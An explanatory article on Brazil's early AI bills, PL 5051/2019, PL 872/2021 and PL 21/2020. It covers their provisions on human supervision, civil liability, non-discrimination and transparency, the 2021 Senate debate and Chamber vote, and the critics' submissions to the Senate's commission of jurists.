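# PL 21/2020 and the earlier Brazilian AI bills that Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva's commission replaced

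## The two short Senate bills of 2019 and 2021

Between 2019 and 2021, members of Brazil's National Congress introduced three short bills (*projetos de lei*, or PLs) to regulate artificial intelligence, none of which became law. Senator Styvenson Valentim introduced PL 5051/2019 and Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo introduced PL 872/2021, both in the Senate. PL 21/2020 began in the Chamber of Deputies, which passed it in September 2021. In 2022 the Senate asked a commission of jurists, chaired by the judge Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, to draft one text that could replace all three.

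### How bills pass, and who pays for harm

A Brazilian bill needs approval from both houses. A senator's bill starts in the Senate and a deputy's in the Chamber, and the other house then reviews it. If the reviewing house approves the text, the bill goes to the President, who signs or vetoes it. If the reviewing house rejects the text, the bill fails. If it amends the text, the bill returns to the house where it began.

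In each house, a member serving as rapporteur studies the bill and its amendments and recommends what to do with them. A rapporteur who finds that individual amendments can't fix a bill can propose a substitute, a complete new text that replaces the old one. The presiding officers can also join bills on the same subject so that the house considers them together.

Much of the debate over these bills concerned civil liability, the duty to compensate someone for harm. Suppose a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian. Under fault-based liability, the pedestrian must show that the defendant acted negligently or intentionally. Under strict liability, the pedestrian only has to show the injury and what caused it, and the defendant is liable even if they were careful. Presumed fault is a middle position, in which the law assumes negligence unless the defendant disproves it.

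Brazil also had a rule on automated decisions before any of the AI bills. Article 20 of the 2018 general data protection law (LGPD) lets people request a review of decisions that affect their interests and are based solely on automated processing of their personal data. Parentoni, Valentini and Alves (2020) point out in *Panorama da regulação da inteligência artificial no Brasil* that the article's current wording no longer requires human participation, so one program may review another's decision.

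### PL 5051/2019: a human supervisor for every system

Valentim proposed his bill on 16 September 2019, according to *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 5051, of 2019* (2019), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The bill has seven articles. Article 1 limits the law to principles for the use of AI in Brazil. Article 2 starts from the idea that AI exists to serve people and improve human welfare, then lists the law's foundations: dignity, freedom, democracy and equality; human rights, plurality and diversity; protection of privacy and personal data; transparent, reliable and auditable systems; and human supervision. Article 3 sets the law's aim of reconciling the value of human work with economic development.

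Article 4, the operative part, provides that AI-based decision systems "shall always be auxiliary to human decision-making". The English wording comes from Senado Federal's *Bill of Law 872/2021* (2021), a set of official translations that covers all three bills. Paragraph 1 requires the form of supervision to suit the type, gravity and implications of the decision. Paragraph 2 places civil liability for harm from an AI system on "its supervisor". In the justification, the explanatory note that accompanies a bill, Valentim presents this as a way to settle doubts about who is liable.

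Under Articles 5 and 6, governments at every level, from the Union to the municipalities, are to promote education, create policies that protect and train workers, guarantee the gradual adoption of AI and regulate its applications proactively. Public bodies that use AI are to seek quality and efficiency in their services. No article names an agency to regulate AI. Article 7 brings the law into force after 45 days. In October 2019 Valentim added a companion bill, PL 5691/2019, for a national AI policy that would encourage development of the technology (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 5691, de 2019*, 2019).

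Parentoni, Valentini and Alves, three legal researchers from Minas Gerais, reviewed PL 5051 article by article. They approved of legislating by principle, since detailed rules quickly become outdated when the technology changes, but they argued that the bill contained legal errors and fitted poorly with how AI works. The bill does not define artificial intelligence, a term that covers very different techniques and uses, so readers cannot tell which programs fall under it. It also has no provision on algorithmic bias, and it lists transparency as a foundation without addressing the problem that more effective systems tend to be harder to explain.

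Parentoni and colleagues' heaviest criticism was of article 4, under which AI must always be auxiliary. They sort AI systems by how large a part each plays in a decision. Some only inform, as a phone assistant does when it lists nearby restaurants. Some recommend, like medical software that proposes treatments and leaves the choice to the doctor. Others decide, such as self-driving cars and the software online banks use to reset customers' credit limits. Article 4 leaves no room for systems that decide, including those built to take over dangerous or unhealthy work.

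Paragraph 1 does not answer the objection, because it lets only the form of supervision vary with the stakes. One might argue that a weekly audit is enough supervision for credit limits. But the opening rule, that the system assists a human decision, applies whatever the stakes, and when software changes a credit limit overnight there is no human decision for it to assist. The objection is to the word "always" more than to human control as such. The three researchers held that only people should make some decisions. They thought full automation inadmissible in public procurement, because the law there depends on an official who decides, gives reasons and answers for the result.

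They also held that the bill conflicted with article 20 of the LGPD. That seems a little strong, because a company could obey both laws by putting a person in charge of every decision. But article 20 covers only fully automated decisions, so the bill would have left it with almost nothing to apply to, even though the bill never mentioned the LGPD.

The liability rule has a different weakness, which is that the supervisor is hard to identify. Parentoni and colleagues ask who it would be for software written by a team in which nobody knows the whole program, or for software that its developer licenses to someone else. With a phone's voice assistant, the supervisor could be the manufacturer or the owner, whose daily use shapes how the assistant behaves, and the answer might change when the owner sells the phone. A self-driving car contains parts from many makers and may carry several users in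 one day.

Even when a person is clearly involved in a decision, it can be hard to tell who should pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a bank uses a program to screen loan applications. The program confuses an applicant with a defaulter of the same name and recommends refusal. A clerk with a few minutes for each file approves the recommendation, and the applicant loses the deposit on a house. The bank has followed the opening rule of article 4, since a person made the decision, but that rule doesn't settle who must cover the applicant's loss.

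PL 5051 does not specify whether the supervisor is the clerk or the bank. The clerk is the more literal reading, because Valentim's justification uses the term "human supervisor", which fits an employee better than a company. On this reading, the applicant has a claim against someone who probably cannot pay it, and paragraph 2 puts no liability on the bank that set the pace of work or on the developer whose program mixed up the names. It is more sensible to treat the bank as the supervisor, because it chose the program and organised the checking. But the applicant hardly needs PL 5051 to hold the bank liable, since Brazil's Consumer Protection Code already makes suppliers liable to consumers regardless of fault.

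The liability clause was written to remove doubt, but it also leaves unsettled whether the clerk may plead that she was careful. If liability is strict, she is liable for an error that she had no time to find. If it depends on fault and she followed the bank's procedure, the applicant may get nothing from her. If a few minutes was too little under paragraph 1 for a decision of this gravity, the failure was in how the bank arranged the supervision, yet the only consequence in article 4 is liability for the supervisor.

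Parentoni and colleagues also raise the question of strict liability, with a harder example. A self-driving car that has passed more than ten thousand hours of tests mistakes a windblown plastic bag for a child, swerves and causes an accident. No part was defective and nobody was negligent. They grant that the scale of AI's risks may justify strict liability, which pushes people to prevent harm or pay for it. But they also argue that no developer can foresee everything a learning system will do, and that liability for the unforeseeable could keep useful products off the market or make them much more expensive. They leave the question open and argue that PL 5051 did too, although it appeared to answer it.

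Their remaining objections are smaller. They feared that "gradual adoption" would forbid the sudden mass use of a system such as an experimental one that detected COVID-19 faster than existing methods. This reads a lot into a guideline for governments, although an opponent of such a system could certainly have cited the guideline. They were plainly right about article 7, which changes nothing because forty-five days is already the default period before a Brazilian law takes effect. They recommended six to twelve months, in line with the country's practice for complex laws.

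### PL 872/2021: duties without anyone to bear them

Vital do Rêgo's bill, *Projeto de Lei n° 872, de 2021*, has six articles and reached the Senate in March 2021. Valentim had written about risk and the protection of workers, but Vital do Rêgo (2021) opens his justification with economic growth, citing forecasts by the consultancy Accenture that AI could double annual growth rates by 2035 and raise productivity by up to 40 per cent. He said the bill was meant to bring into Brazilian law the ethical frameworks in use around the world, above all the Montreal Declaration, a statement of principles launched in 2018 by a group at the University of Montreal, and the 2019 recommendations of the OECD, the organisation of mostly wealthy economies.

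The debt shows in the wording. Inclusive growth, sustainable development, democratic values and human intervention where necessary, all of which appear in articles 2 and 3, are OECD themes. The list in article 4 begins with items close to principles of the Montreal Declaration. AI solutions "must" (*devem*):

- respect people's autonomy;
- be compatible with social and cultural diversity, and not restrict personal choices of lifestyle;
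- preserve the bonds of solidarity among peoples and generations;
- be open to democratic scrutiny, debate and control by the population;
- contain safety tools that permit human intervention;
- provide traceable decisions, free of discriminatory or prejudiced bias;
- follow governance standards for the continuous management of risk.

Article 5 sets guidelines for governments: digital education, training, research investment, tax incentives for companies that innovate and, again, the gradual adoption of AI. Article 6 puts the law into force on the day of publication.

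Vital do Rêgo's bill omits both the supervisor and the liability clause of PL 5051. Article 4 places all its duties on the "AI solution", which no one can sue or fine. The bill does not assign the duties to the developer, the seller or the user, gives no authority the task of checking compliance and sets no penalty for a breach. These omissions do no harm in a declaration of principles, which people sign up to and try to follow, but Vital do Rêgo copied such a declaration into a statute without specifying who owes what to whom, as a statute must.

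### The Senate debate of July 2021

The bill came close to a vote. According to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 872, de 2021* (2021), the official record of its progress, it went on the agenda for 26 May 2021, with Senator Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur. Senators had filed 17 amendments by that afternoon, and the Senate withdrew the bill from the agenda the same day. Jean Paul Prates proposed an amendment on risk assessment, and Rogério Carvalho proposed others on transparency and explainability, employment policy and incentives for start-ups. Valentim proposed the last, Amendment 17, and also asked the Senate to join the bill with his own.

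Gomes and other senators then called a public debate, held on 16 July and transcribed in Senado Federal's *81ª Sessão de Debates Temáticos* (2021). Eduardo Girão, who chaired it, said the amendments widened the bill considerably. They dealt with jobs, false news and hate speech, disability, adult education, and civil liability for decisions made by AI systems, and some proposed a tighter definition of AI. Twelve guests had five minutes each. Four represented technology industry associations, most of the others held government posts, and none came from a consumer, labour or digital rights organisation.

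Several focused on the gap in article 4. Jackline Conca of the Ministry of the Economy observed that the bill did not distinguish between citizens, public bodies and companies, and so created duties that some of them could not meet. She asked what democratic scrutiny would mean for an algorithm that controls factory sensors. Dora Kaufman, a professor at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo, noted that the bill had no fine for non-compliance and did not say which body would enforce it. She added that developers can reduce bias in current systems but cannot eliminate it, which makes a duty to provide unbiased decisions impossible to fulfil as written. Fabricio da Mota Alves, a member of the national data protection council, thought general principles were a good way to begin a debate but not sufficient for regulation, which in his view needed accountability, record-keeping and a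 body able to impose penalties.

Conca worried that the duties would be impossible to meet, and Mota Alves worried that they would go unenforced. The same drafting invites both complaints. With no regulator to define the terms, judges would have to interpret them case by case, and neither a company nor an injured person could predict the outcome.

Two industry representatives used examples to argue against mandatory human supervision. Loren Spíndola, of the software companies' association Abes, asked her listeners to imagine a spam filter that needed a person to confirm each unwanted message, or a pacemaker that waited for a doctor's approval before it acted. Rafael Krug, of the IT companies' federation Fenainfo, criticized Amendment 17, which he took to require constant human involvement. He said a city with intelligent traffic lights would need an officer at every junction, and farmers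 would have to fly alongside their drones.

These examples are evidence against the rule in PL 5051 that AI must always be auxiliary. They barely apply to the original text of PL 872, which required only tools that permit intervention, and a pacemaker that a doctor can adjust has those. Krug's example of an officer at every junction assumes stricter supervision than even PL 5051 required, since that bill let the form of supervision vary with the decision. Both speakers had a stronger case against gradual adoption. Spíndola pointed out that the bill gave no criterion for it, such as the maturity of a system, and Krug praised Senator Rose de Freitas for seeking to delete it.

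Most of the speakers wanted to wait. Luis Felipe Monteiro, the federal secretary for digital government, said the greatest risk Brazil faced was obstructing the technology. Sergio Paulo Gallindo, of the industry association Brasscom, argued that the Civil Code already allowed for the repair of damage. Others asked for delay because they wanted a better law. Waldemar Ortunho, the head of the data protection authority, urged caution but also said an AI law should have a regulatory or supervisory body. Kaufman contrasted the four pages of PL 872 with the 108 of the European Commission's April 2021 proposal, which she thought was still full of gaps. When Girão mentioned a possible vote within months, she objected, and he backed down. Senator Izalci Lucas, who recalled spending nearly two terms as a deputy on Brazil's internet law, said the bill should not be approved that year, and perhaps not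 the next.

Spíndola had suggested that the rapporteur consider a substitute written with broad public participation. Gomes did not produce one that year, and the amendments did not come to a vote. According to the Senado Federal, the Senate's presidency joined PL 872 and PL 5051 to PL 21/2020, which had arrived from the Chamber, in February 2022.

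## PL 21/2020 from Bismarck's proposal to the text the Chamber passed

Deputy Eduardo Bismarck introduced PL 21/2020 in the Chamber on 4 February 2020, less than five months after Valentim's bill reached the Senate. The labour judge Oscar Krost writes in *Projeto de Lei no 21/2020 e a regulação da inteligência artificial* that Bismarck, in his justification for the bill, regarded the spread of AI as inevitable and cited the OECD's 2019 principles, which 42 countries, including Brazil, had signed. Bismarck promised a people-centred approach aimed at innovation, productivity and welfare.

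### Bismarck's original bill

The original bill has sixteen articles, more than the two Senate bills together, and unlike PL 872 it specifies who owes each duty. Data Privacy Brasil (2021), a research and training organisation, reprints the bill in full in its comments to the Chamber. Article 2 defines "AI agents" as the people, companies and public bodies that take part in a system's life cycle. Development agents plan and design the system, collect and process its data, build the model, test it or deploy it. Operation agents run and monitor it. "Interested parties" are anyone involved in or affected by a system, directly or indirectly, including the agents themselves.

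Article 7 gives interested parties the right to know which institution is responsible for a system, to get clear information about criteria and procedures that adversely affect them, and to learn how the system uses their sensitive data. They can ask the institution or another agent at any time, and article 8 confirms that they can go to court, alone or as a group. Under article 9, agents must disclose the responsible institution, explain the system's criteria, comply with the LGPD and protect the system against cyberattacks. They may deploy it only after adequately assessing its aims, benefits and risks. Whoever established the system must shut it down if human control is no longer possible.

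Under this bill, the loan applicant whom a bank's program mistook for a defaulter would have been an interested party, and both the bank and the developer would have been AI agents. The applicant could have asked either of them which criteria had counted against the application, although trade secrets limited what they had to disclose. Article 9 makes agents responsible for a system's decisions "in the form of the law", so the applicant would have had to seek compensation under the existing codes. Bismarck wrote no liability rule of his own and so avoided the question PL 5051 raised about the supervisor.

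The original bill also created an AI impact report, a document in which agents describe the system's life cycle and the measures they take against its risks at each phase. Article 13 let federal, state and municipal governments ask agents to publish one if the governments justified the need. An agent that received no such request had to assess the risks before deployment but did not have to write the report.

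In *Nota Técnica sobre o Projeto de Lei 21/2020*, completed at the Fundação Getulio Vargas in August 2021, Salomão, Leme and colleagues (2022) classed these duties as binding law rather than advice, but noted that the bill set no penalty for breaking them. They found Bismarck's caution understandable, since no other country had a detailed legislative proposal on responsibility for AI in February 2020.

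Deputy Luísa Canziani, the rapporteur, removed most of these provisions in her 2021 substitute. It dropped the definitions of agents and interested parties, the article on lawsuits, the list of duties, the impact report, and references to workers' rights, explainability and the traceability of decisions. It no longer required a risk assessment before deployment or the shutdown of a system that people could not control. Canziani kept the core of the definition of an AI system, and she kept the principle against discrimination and some of the rights to information in weaker form.

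### From committee to the vote

The bill reached the Chamber's science and technology committee on 12 February 2020, according to Krost. In 2021 it moved to the urgency procedure, which lets the full Chamber vote without waiting for the committees to finish. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill 21/2020 approved by House of Representatives* lists a Chamber approval on 6 July 2021, twelve weeks before the final vote. This was probably the urgency vote, since Salomão and colleagues wrote on 16 August that the bill was already on the floor agenda under that procedure.

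The committee still held a hearing in August. Rony Vainzof (2021), in *Princípios, direitos e deveres para o uso de IA (PL 21/2020)*, his slides for the São Paulo industry federation FIESP, asked the deputies not to ban any use of AI in advance and not to list high-risk uses in the law. But he wanted the law to set mandatory duties for systems that a statute or a regulator later designated as high-risk, including impact analysis, control of training data, documentation, automatic logs, and tests of accuracy and security. The Chamber passed Canziani's substitute, which has no bans or list but also omits the mandatory duties, making it lighter on high-risk systems than the industry federation had requested.

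Bruno Bioni, the founder of Data Privacy Brasil, also spoke at a committee hearing. His organisation then proposed requiring agents to prepare a public impact report before deploying any high-risk system. The Workers' Party (PT) took a similar proposal to the floor.

Deputies debated PL 21/2020 in the same sitting in which they approved a cooking-gas subsidy, and Congresso em Foco's *Câmara aprova auxílio social para gás de cozinha* covers both. Canziani told the Chamber that she had drawn on the best international experience, taking risk-based management from the European Union and concepts of AI from the OECD. She warned that not passing the bill that day would inhibit investment. Another deputy, from the centrist MDB, said that Brazil could not fall behind.

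The PT had asked for a postponement but withdrew the request and voted in favour. Only the left-wing party PSOL opposed the bill, and its deputy Talíria Petrone argued that there had been too little discussion and too few hearings. Deputies rejected two PT amendments, one requiring a prior impact study and a public report for high-risk systems and the other on user participation as a safeguard against discrimination. The Chamber passed the substitute on 29 September 2021 by 413 votes to 15, according to the law firm TozziniFreire's *House of Representatives approves the Brazilian "Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence"* (2021).

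Canziani's account of her sources is only partly accurate. The substitute ties regulation to risk, and its list of AI techniques closely follows an annex to the European Commission's proposal of April 2021. But it omits the Commission's proposed bans on certain practices, its requirements for high-risk systems, and its fines of up to 30 million euros or 6 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. Canziani's argument about investment is plausible if investors mainly want settled rules, but her text left most of the rules to later regulation.

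### What the law would cover

Article 1 reflects the change of approach. Bismarck's version established "principles, rights, duties and governance instruments". The Chamber text established foundations and principles for AI, and guidelines for how public authorities promote and act on it.

Article 2 defines an AI system as one that works from objectives set by humans, can learn from data to perceive, interpret and interact with its environment, and makes predictions, recommendations, classifications or decisions. The article lists machine learning, systems based on knowledge or logic, and statistical methods as examples of AI techniques. It excludes automation that only follows predefined parameters and cannot learn in this way.

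The exclusion sensibly keeps payroll programs and other ordinary software out of the law, but it also makes coverage depend on how a program works, regardless of its effect on people. The law would cover a bank that trains a model on past repayments, but not one that refuses every applicant with a registered debt under a rule its staff wrote, even though the refusal might harm the applicant just as much. Many systems based on knowledge or logic also seem to be both on the article's list and outside the law, because they apply rules that experts wrote in advance and never learn. The exclusion would probably prevail because it is more specific.

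Article 3 sets the aims of using AI in Brazil, among them scientific development, competitiveness, better public services and environmental protection. Article 4 lists fifteen foundations. They include human rights, non-discrimination, data protection and free enterprise, as well as "freedom of business models" within the law and the encouragement of self-regulation through codes of conduct and good-practice guides. A final paragraph allows these codes to serve as indications of compliance. A company accused of neglecting a risk could therefore cite its industry's code as evidence in its favour, though the code would not be conclusive.

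### The eight principles

Article 5 sets out eight principles: beneficial purpose, the centrality of the human being, non-discrimination, the search for neutrality, transparency, security and prevention, responsible innovation, and the availability of data.

Bismarck's proposal defined non-discrimination as the "impossibility" (*impossibilidade*) of using AI for discriminatory, illegal or abusive purposes. The Chamber of Deputies' text changed this to *mitigação da possibilidade*, or "mitigation of the possibility" in the Chamber's English version, *Bill of Law No. 21, of 2020* (2020). The principle of the search for neutrality is weaker still, a "recommendation" that those who develop and operate AI systems "seek to identify and mitigate" biases contrary to existing law. CyberBRICS's *Non-official Translation of the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Bill, n. 21/2020* has "illicit or abusive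 discriminatory purposes", which is narrower than the Portuguese, where discriminatory, illegal and abusive purposes are separate items.

Kaufman had reminded the Senate that developers cannot eliminate bias, so softer verbs are defensible there. That reason doesn't apply to non-discrimination, which concerns the purposes for which people use a system. An employer who sets a hiring program to reject older applicants does so deliberately, and a law can forbid it. Brazilian law already did, so the program would have remained illegal under the Chamber text, but the text's non-discrimination principle would have added little to the existing ban.

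Under the transparency principle, people have a right to clear, accessible and accurate information in three cases:

- when they are communicating directly with an AI system, such as a customer-service chatbot;
- about the identity of the company or other legal entity responsible for operating the system, or of the individual who operates it alone;
- about the general criteria that guide the system, where it may pose a relevant risk to fundamental rights.

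Trade secrets and any law that provides otherwise override all three. The first is stronger than anything in the original bill, which mentioned only making people aware of their interactions with AI. The third is narrower than Bismarck's article 7. Under the original bill, the loan applicant could have asked for the criteria if the program had affected them adversely. The Chamber text would first require the applicant to establish a potential risk to fundamental rights, and would then give them only general criteria.

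The principles of security and responsible innovation replaced parts of the old list of duties. Operators are to manage risks throughout a system's life, using reasonable and economically viable means available at the time. Developers and operators are to document their internal management and take responsibility for results, within the limits of their participation, the context and the available technology.

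The last principle, the availability of data, was new. Under it, using protected data, databases and texts to train AI systems does not infringe copyright, as long as the owner's normal exploitation of the work is unaffected. This is in effect a copyright exception, and a developer could have relied on it in court as soon as the law took effect. It is more definite than anything article 5 offers people harmed by AI systems. But the condition is open to dispute. For example, if a newspaper sells licences to AI developers, a court would have to decide whether those sales are part of the normal exploitation of its articles.

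### Instructions to future regulators

Article 6 is addressed to public authorities, and gives them six directions to follow when they regulate AI:

1. Make specific rules only when "absolutely necessary" to ensure compliance with existing law.
2. Act through the body competent for each sector.
3. Keep regulation proportionate to concrete risks, and weigh these against the system's benefits and the risks of similar systems without AI.
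4. Base rules on evidence and consult the public first.
5. Carry out a regulatory impact analysis before adopting a rule.
6. Base rules on liability on fault, "unless the law provides otherwise".

The fifth direction required a regulatory impact analysis, in which the government studies the likely effects of a rule before adopting it. This is easily confused with Bismarck's impact report, in which companies described the risks of their AI systems. The substitute removed that report.

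Under the sixth direction, those who write future liability rules should prefer fault-based liability and consider how far each party took part, which harms the rules are meant to prevent or repair, and how a party can show compliance through reasonable efforts. The direction does not itself require an injured person to prove fault. Because of the words "unless the law provides otherwise", statutes that already impose strict liability would stay in force, and Congress could pass more of them.

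Paragraph 3 keeps strict liability in consumer relations under the Consumer Protection Code, but agents are liable only "within the limit of their effective participation in the harmful event". The bank in the loan example would have remained strictly liable to its customer, at least for its own part in the error. Paragraph 4 makes public bodies and private providers of public services liable for harm that their agents cause, and lets them recover the money from an agent who acted negligently or intentionally. The preference for fault would matter most where no strict liability rule applies, for instance when one company's AI system causes losses to another business.

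Two further paragraphs deal with levels of risk. Where risk is low, authorities "must" (*deverá*) encourage responsible innovation with flexible regulatory techniques. Where they find high risk in a particular case, they "may" (*poderá*) request information about security and prevention measures, subject to trade secrets. The text does not define high risk or set a penalty for a company that refuses to answer. Bismarck's article 13 had also left the request to the government's discretion, but it would have led to a published report on the whole life cycle rather than information for the authority about certain measures.

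### Who would write the rules

Under Article 7, governments are to encourage investment, training and international cooperation, and to favour instruments such as regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision.

Article 8 leaves the application of articles 6 and 7 to sector bodies with technical competence, under regulations from the federal executive. These bodies must monitor how risks are managed in concrete cases, recognise self-regulatory institutions and "establish rights, duties and responsibilities". The rights and duties that Bismarck had written into his bill could therefore return only through later regulation.

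If the health regulator wanted to require hospitals to assess diagnostic software before using it, the regulator would first have to show that a specific rule was absolutely necessary, compare the software's risks with its benefits and with the risks of diagnosis without AI, consult the public and complete a regulatory impact analysis. Each step is reasonable on its own, and a health regulator knows more about diagnosis than Congress does. But hospitals would have no such duty under the bill until the regulator had finished these steps, and the bill set no date by which it had to start.

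Article 9 gives the Union, Brazil's federal level, exclusive power to legislate on AI. It does so by defining AI systems a second time, as "technological representations" from informatics and computer science. This odd wording is meant to bring AI under article 22 of the Constitution, which reserves legislation on informatics to the Union. Krost had recommended uniform national rules in his commentary on the original bill, which did not divide powers between the levels of government. The article is also the best support for Canziani's argument about investment, since companies would not face a different AI law in each state. But an ordinary statute cannot change the Constitution's division of powers, so a state that disagreed could still have challenged the article in court.

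Article 10 brings the law into force 90 days after publication, compared with 30 in the original bill. Arthur Lira, the Chamber's president, sent the text to the Senate on 30 September 2021, the day after the vote.

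## Why critics found the bills too thin, 2021–2022

In the weeks before the September 2021 vote, critics of PL 21/2020 commented on Bismarck's original bill. In 2022, when the Senate's commission of jurists invited written comments, critics addressed the Chamber text, sometimes alongside the two Senate bills. The Chamber text was Canziani's substitute, which had removed many of the provisions that the earlier critics wanted to strengthen.

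### Duties without penalties

Data Privacy Brasil argued that the original bill relied so heavily on principles that it gave up the coercive force of a statute. The organisation accepted that regulation by strict command and sanction had also fallen short in the past, and it wanted to combine this approach with principles. Other countries had mostly begun with voluntary ethical codes and were moving towards legislation, so a Brazilian law made up of principles would be behind from the start.

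Salomão and colleagues called the same bill binding, but this is mostly a difference of emphasis. They distinguish coercion, by which the state compels someone to obey a rule, from a sanction, which punishes a breach. The original bill allowed coercion but included no sanctions. The loan applicant could have asked a judge to order the bank to explain its criteria, but the bill did not empower any authority to fine the bank for refusing. Salomão and colleagues recommended adding penalties, which the European Commission's proposal included.

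The objection is stronger against the Chamber text, which no longer had the list of duties that Salomão and colleagues relied on when they called the bill binding. In *Brazilian Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, submitted to the jurists for the research institute IRIS, Silva, Rodrigues and colleagues objected that the text provided no means of inspection. They thought codes of conduct were useful alongside binding controls but easy to ignore on their own. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL) in Washington, which analysed all three bills in *Brazil’s Draft Laws on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), accepted self-regulation for low-risk systems but rejected it for those that seriously affect human rights.

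The bill's wording supports most of this criticism. "No means of inspection" is a slight overstatement because article 8 requires sector bodies to monitor how companies manage risk in specific cases. But the bill gives those bodies no new power to act on what they find.

ICNL also objected that article 6 ties regulation to risk without listing the factors that make a system risky. It suggested several, including the degree of human control, the number of people affected, the severity of the possible harm, how easily someone could detect and repair that harm, and the amount of personal data involved. Without such a list, two regulators could classify the same software differently. ICNL did not address the comparisons that article 6 does require, but these are useful only after someone has estimated the risk.

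### The case for principles and existing regulators

The law firm TozziniFreire Advogados (2022) defended the Chamber's approach in a letter to the jurists. It argued that a detailed duty that suits one industry may obstruct another, and that technical progress may soon make such a duty obsolete. It wanted the law to set out principles and leave supervision to the bodies that already regulate each field, such as the central bank, the telecommunications and insurance regulators, the competition authority and the consumer protection system. The firm saw no need for a new agency and opposed compulsory impact assessments, which it thought would discourage development.

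Ivo Corrêa had made a similar case in the legal news outlet Jota in August 2021, in a passage that Data Privacy Brasil quotes. He argued that regulation would have to differ greatly between health, public security and aviation, and he warned against creating an all-powerful AI authority or making the data protection authority responsible for regulating AI.

This is a good argument where a strong regulator exists. The central bank already supervises the bank in the loan example and understands credit better than a new AI agency would. The argument is much weaker for public security, one of Corrêa's examples, because no body supervises police software as the central bank supervises banks, and the LGPD does not apply to data processed solely for public security. Silva and colleagues pointed out that facial recognition was spreading quickly in Brazilian public spaces despite its known bias against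 black people. A police force using it would have remained answerable to prosecutors and the courts, but the Chamber text named no technical body to check the software.

Data Privacy Brasil agreed that sector bodies should use their experience, but wanted a council of government, business, civil society and academic members to coordinate them. It cited Brazil's Internet Steering Committee as a precedent but acknowledged that such councils generally have no binding powers, so the council would have done little about the missing penalties.

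In a passage on the precautionary principle, which calls for protective measures even when the science is uncertain, TozziniFreire Advogados suggested requiring risk assessments and prior environmental impact studies. This is hard to reconcile with the firm's view that formal AI impact assessments should be optional.

Some critics wanted to add duties to the Chamber text rather than start again. In *Contribuições escritas a respeito dos Projetos de Lei*, Sarlet, Corrêa and Oliveira (2022) wrote to the jurists on behalf of an AI ethics society and two graduate programmes at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio Grande do Sul. They compared the three bills article by article and took PL 21/2020 as their base. They kept the sector regulators and the flexible treatment of low-risk systems, but deleted the rule that authorities may regulate only when "absolutely necessary". They also proposed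 requiring impact reports before deployment, including from public bodies, and giving companies two years to adapt instead of 90 days.

Vainzof, speaking for São Paulo's industry federation (FIESP), had asked for something similar in his slides, though only for high-risk systems. Support for binding duties therefore extended beyond the digital rights organisations. An industry representative's willingness to accept several specific duties also weakens the claim that any such duty would stifle innovation.

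The critics disagreed about which systems the law should cover. Sarlet and colleagues objected to excluding programs that cannot learn, which they said would leave out the chess computer Deep Blue, many industrial robots and some combat drones. Silva and colleagues thought the exclusion was correct because AI usually involves learning and perceiving the environment. Sarlet and colleagues have the better argument if the purpose is to prevent harm, since a drone can kill just as easily whether it learns or follows fixed rules.

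Their list of proposed bans is less convincing. It includes autonomous weapons and systems that impersonate humans to manipulate people, but also the "profiling" of individuals and anything that hinders the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. Read literally, the ban on profiling would end ordinary credit scoring, and judges would have to decide which software hinders goals as broad as ending poverty. Sarlet and colleagues criticised PL 21/2020 for leaving risk to subjective judgement, but these bans would also depend on subjective judgement, with heavier consequences.

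### Discrimination: a recommendation or a duty

Silva and colleagues objected to the softened wording on discrimination in article 5 of the Chamber text. They argued that it conflicted with the Constitution and with the Inter-American Convention against Racism, which Brazil promulgated in January 2022, after the Chamber's vote. They also wanted an explicit anti-racist principle, because the bill ignored the debate on algorithmic racism (discrimination against black people through automated technologies). They thought the weak wording could allow violations of fundamental rights and leave nobody accountable for them.

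The last claim is too strong. The convention has the rank of a constitutional amendment in Brazil, so an ordinary law could not have permitted what it forbids. The weak wording matters more for unintended bias. A lender's model might learn from old repayment records and refuse black applicants more often than white applicants with the same finances. Existing bans are harder to apply in such a case because the lender may not know about the problem, and article 5 only recommends looking for it.

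TozziniFreire Advogados answered such demands much as Kaufman had in the Senate, by arguing that no algorithm can be free of all bias. The firm feared that requiring bias-free algorithms would discourage development, so it wanted the correction of bias to remain a principle. This is a sound objection to a duty to guarantee a result, but Sarlet and colleagues asked for a duty to take preventive measures, arguing that developers already have tools for reducing bias. The lender could meet that duty by comparing refusal rates between groups and correcting the disparities it found, even if some bias remained.

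ICNL traced part of the problem to data. A policing system trained on records of discriminatory patrols and arrests will repeat the discrimination, yet ICNL said that none of the bills mentions training data. The Chamber text does mention it once, in the copyright exception of article 5. That text protects developers' access to training data but sets no standard for its quality, which supports ICNL's criticism more strongly than leaving the subject out would have. ICNL also cited research as showing that 85 per cent of AI systems produce erroneous outcomes because of bias, but the figure was a forecast from a 2018 press release by the consultancy Gartner.

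### What a person could find out

Silva and colleagues said the three rights to information in the Chamber text were a step back from article 20 of the LGPD, which entitles people to clear information about the criteria and procedures behind an automated decision.

This overstates the law, since article 20 would have stayed in force and the Chamber text lists harmony with the LGPD among its foundations. But article 20 covers only fully automated decisions, and a decision can fall outside it if a clerk approves it. Silva and colleagues cite a Transparência Brasil paper, which found that public bodies in Brazil often use automated tools but that their decisions generally cannot be called fully automated. On a literal reading of article 20, people could almost never claim the right to review. Silva and colleagues therefore wanted a right to human review, whether or not a machine had made the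 whole decision.

TozziniFreire Advogados answered that Congress had already settled the matter when it accepted a veto of the LGPD provision requiring a human reviewer. Congress did accept the veto, but the veto concerned who carries out the review and left open whether people should have a right to review when a clerk has approved the machine's recommendation.

ICNL complained that the transparency rules told people that AI was being used but not what it did. For example, a loan applicant who was told the program's general criteria might learn that it considers past defaults, but not that the defaults it found belonged to someone else with the same name.

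Salomão and colleagues had already raised a practical difficulty with explanation in the original bill. Bismarck promised "clear and adequate" information without specifying whether an ordinary person or an expert had to understand it. Some techniques for explaining models produce equations that would mean nothing to the applicant, and some models are too opaque for a complete explanation. Salomão and colleagues drew on guidance from the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, which distinguishes explanations of:

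- the reasons for a decision;
- who is responsible for the system;
- the data used;
- the steps taken to make decisions fair;
- the system's safety and performance;
- its effects on people and society.

The applicant mainly needs the third. A copy of the records the program used would reveal the mistake, and the bank could provide it without explaining the model. A law that specified which explanation people could request would have avoided much of the difficulty.

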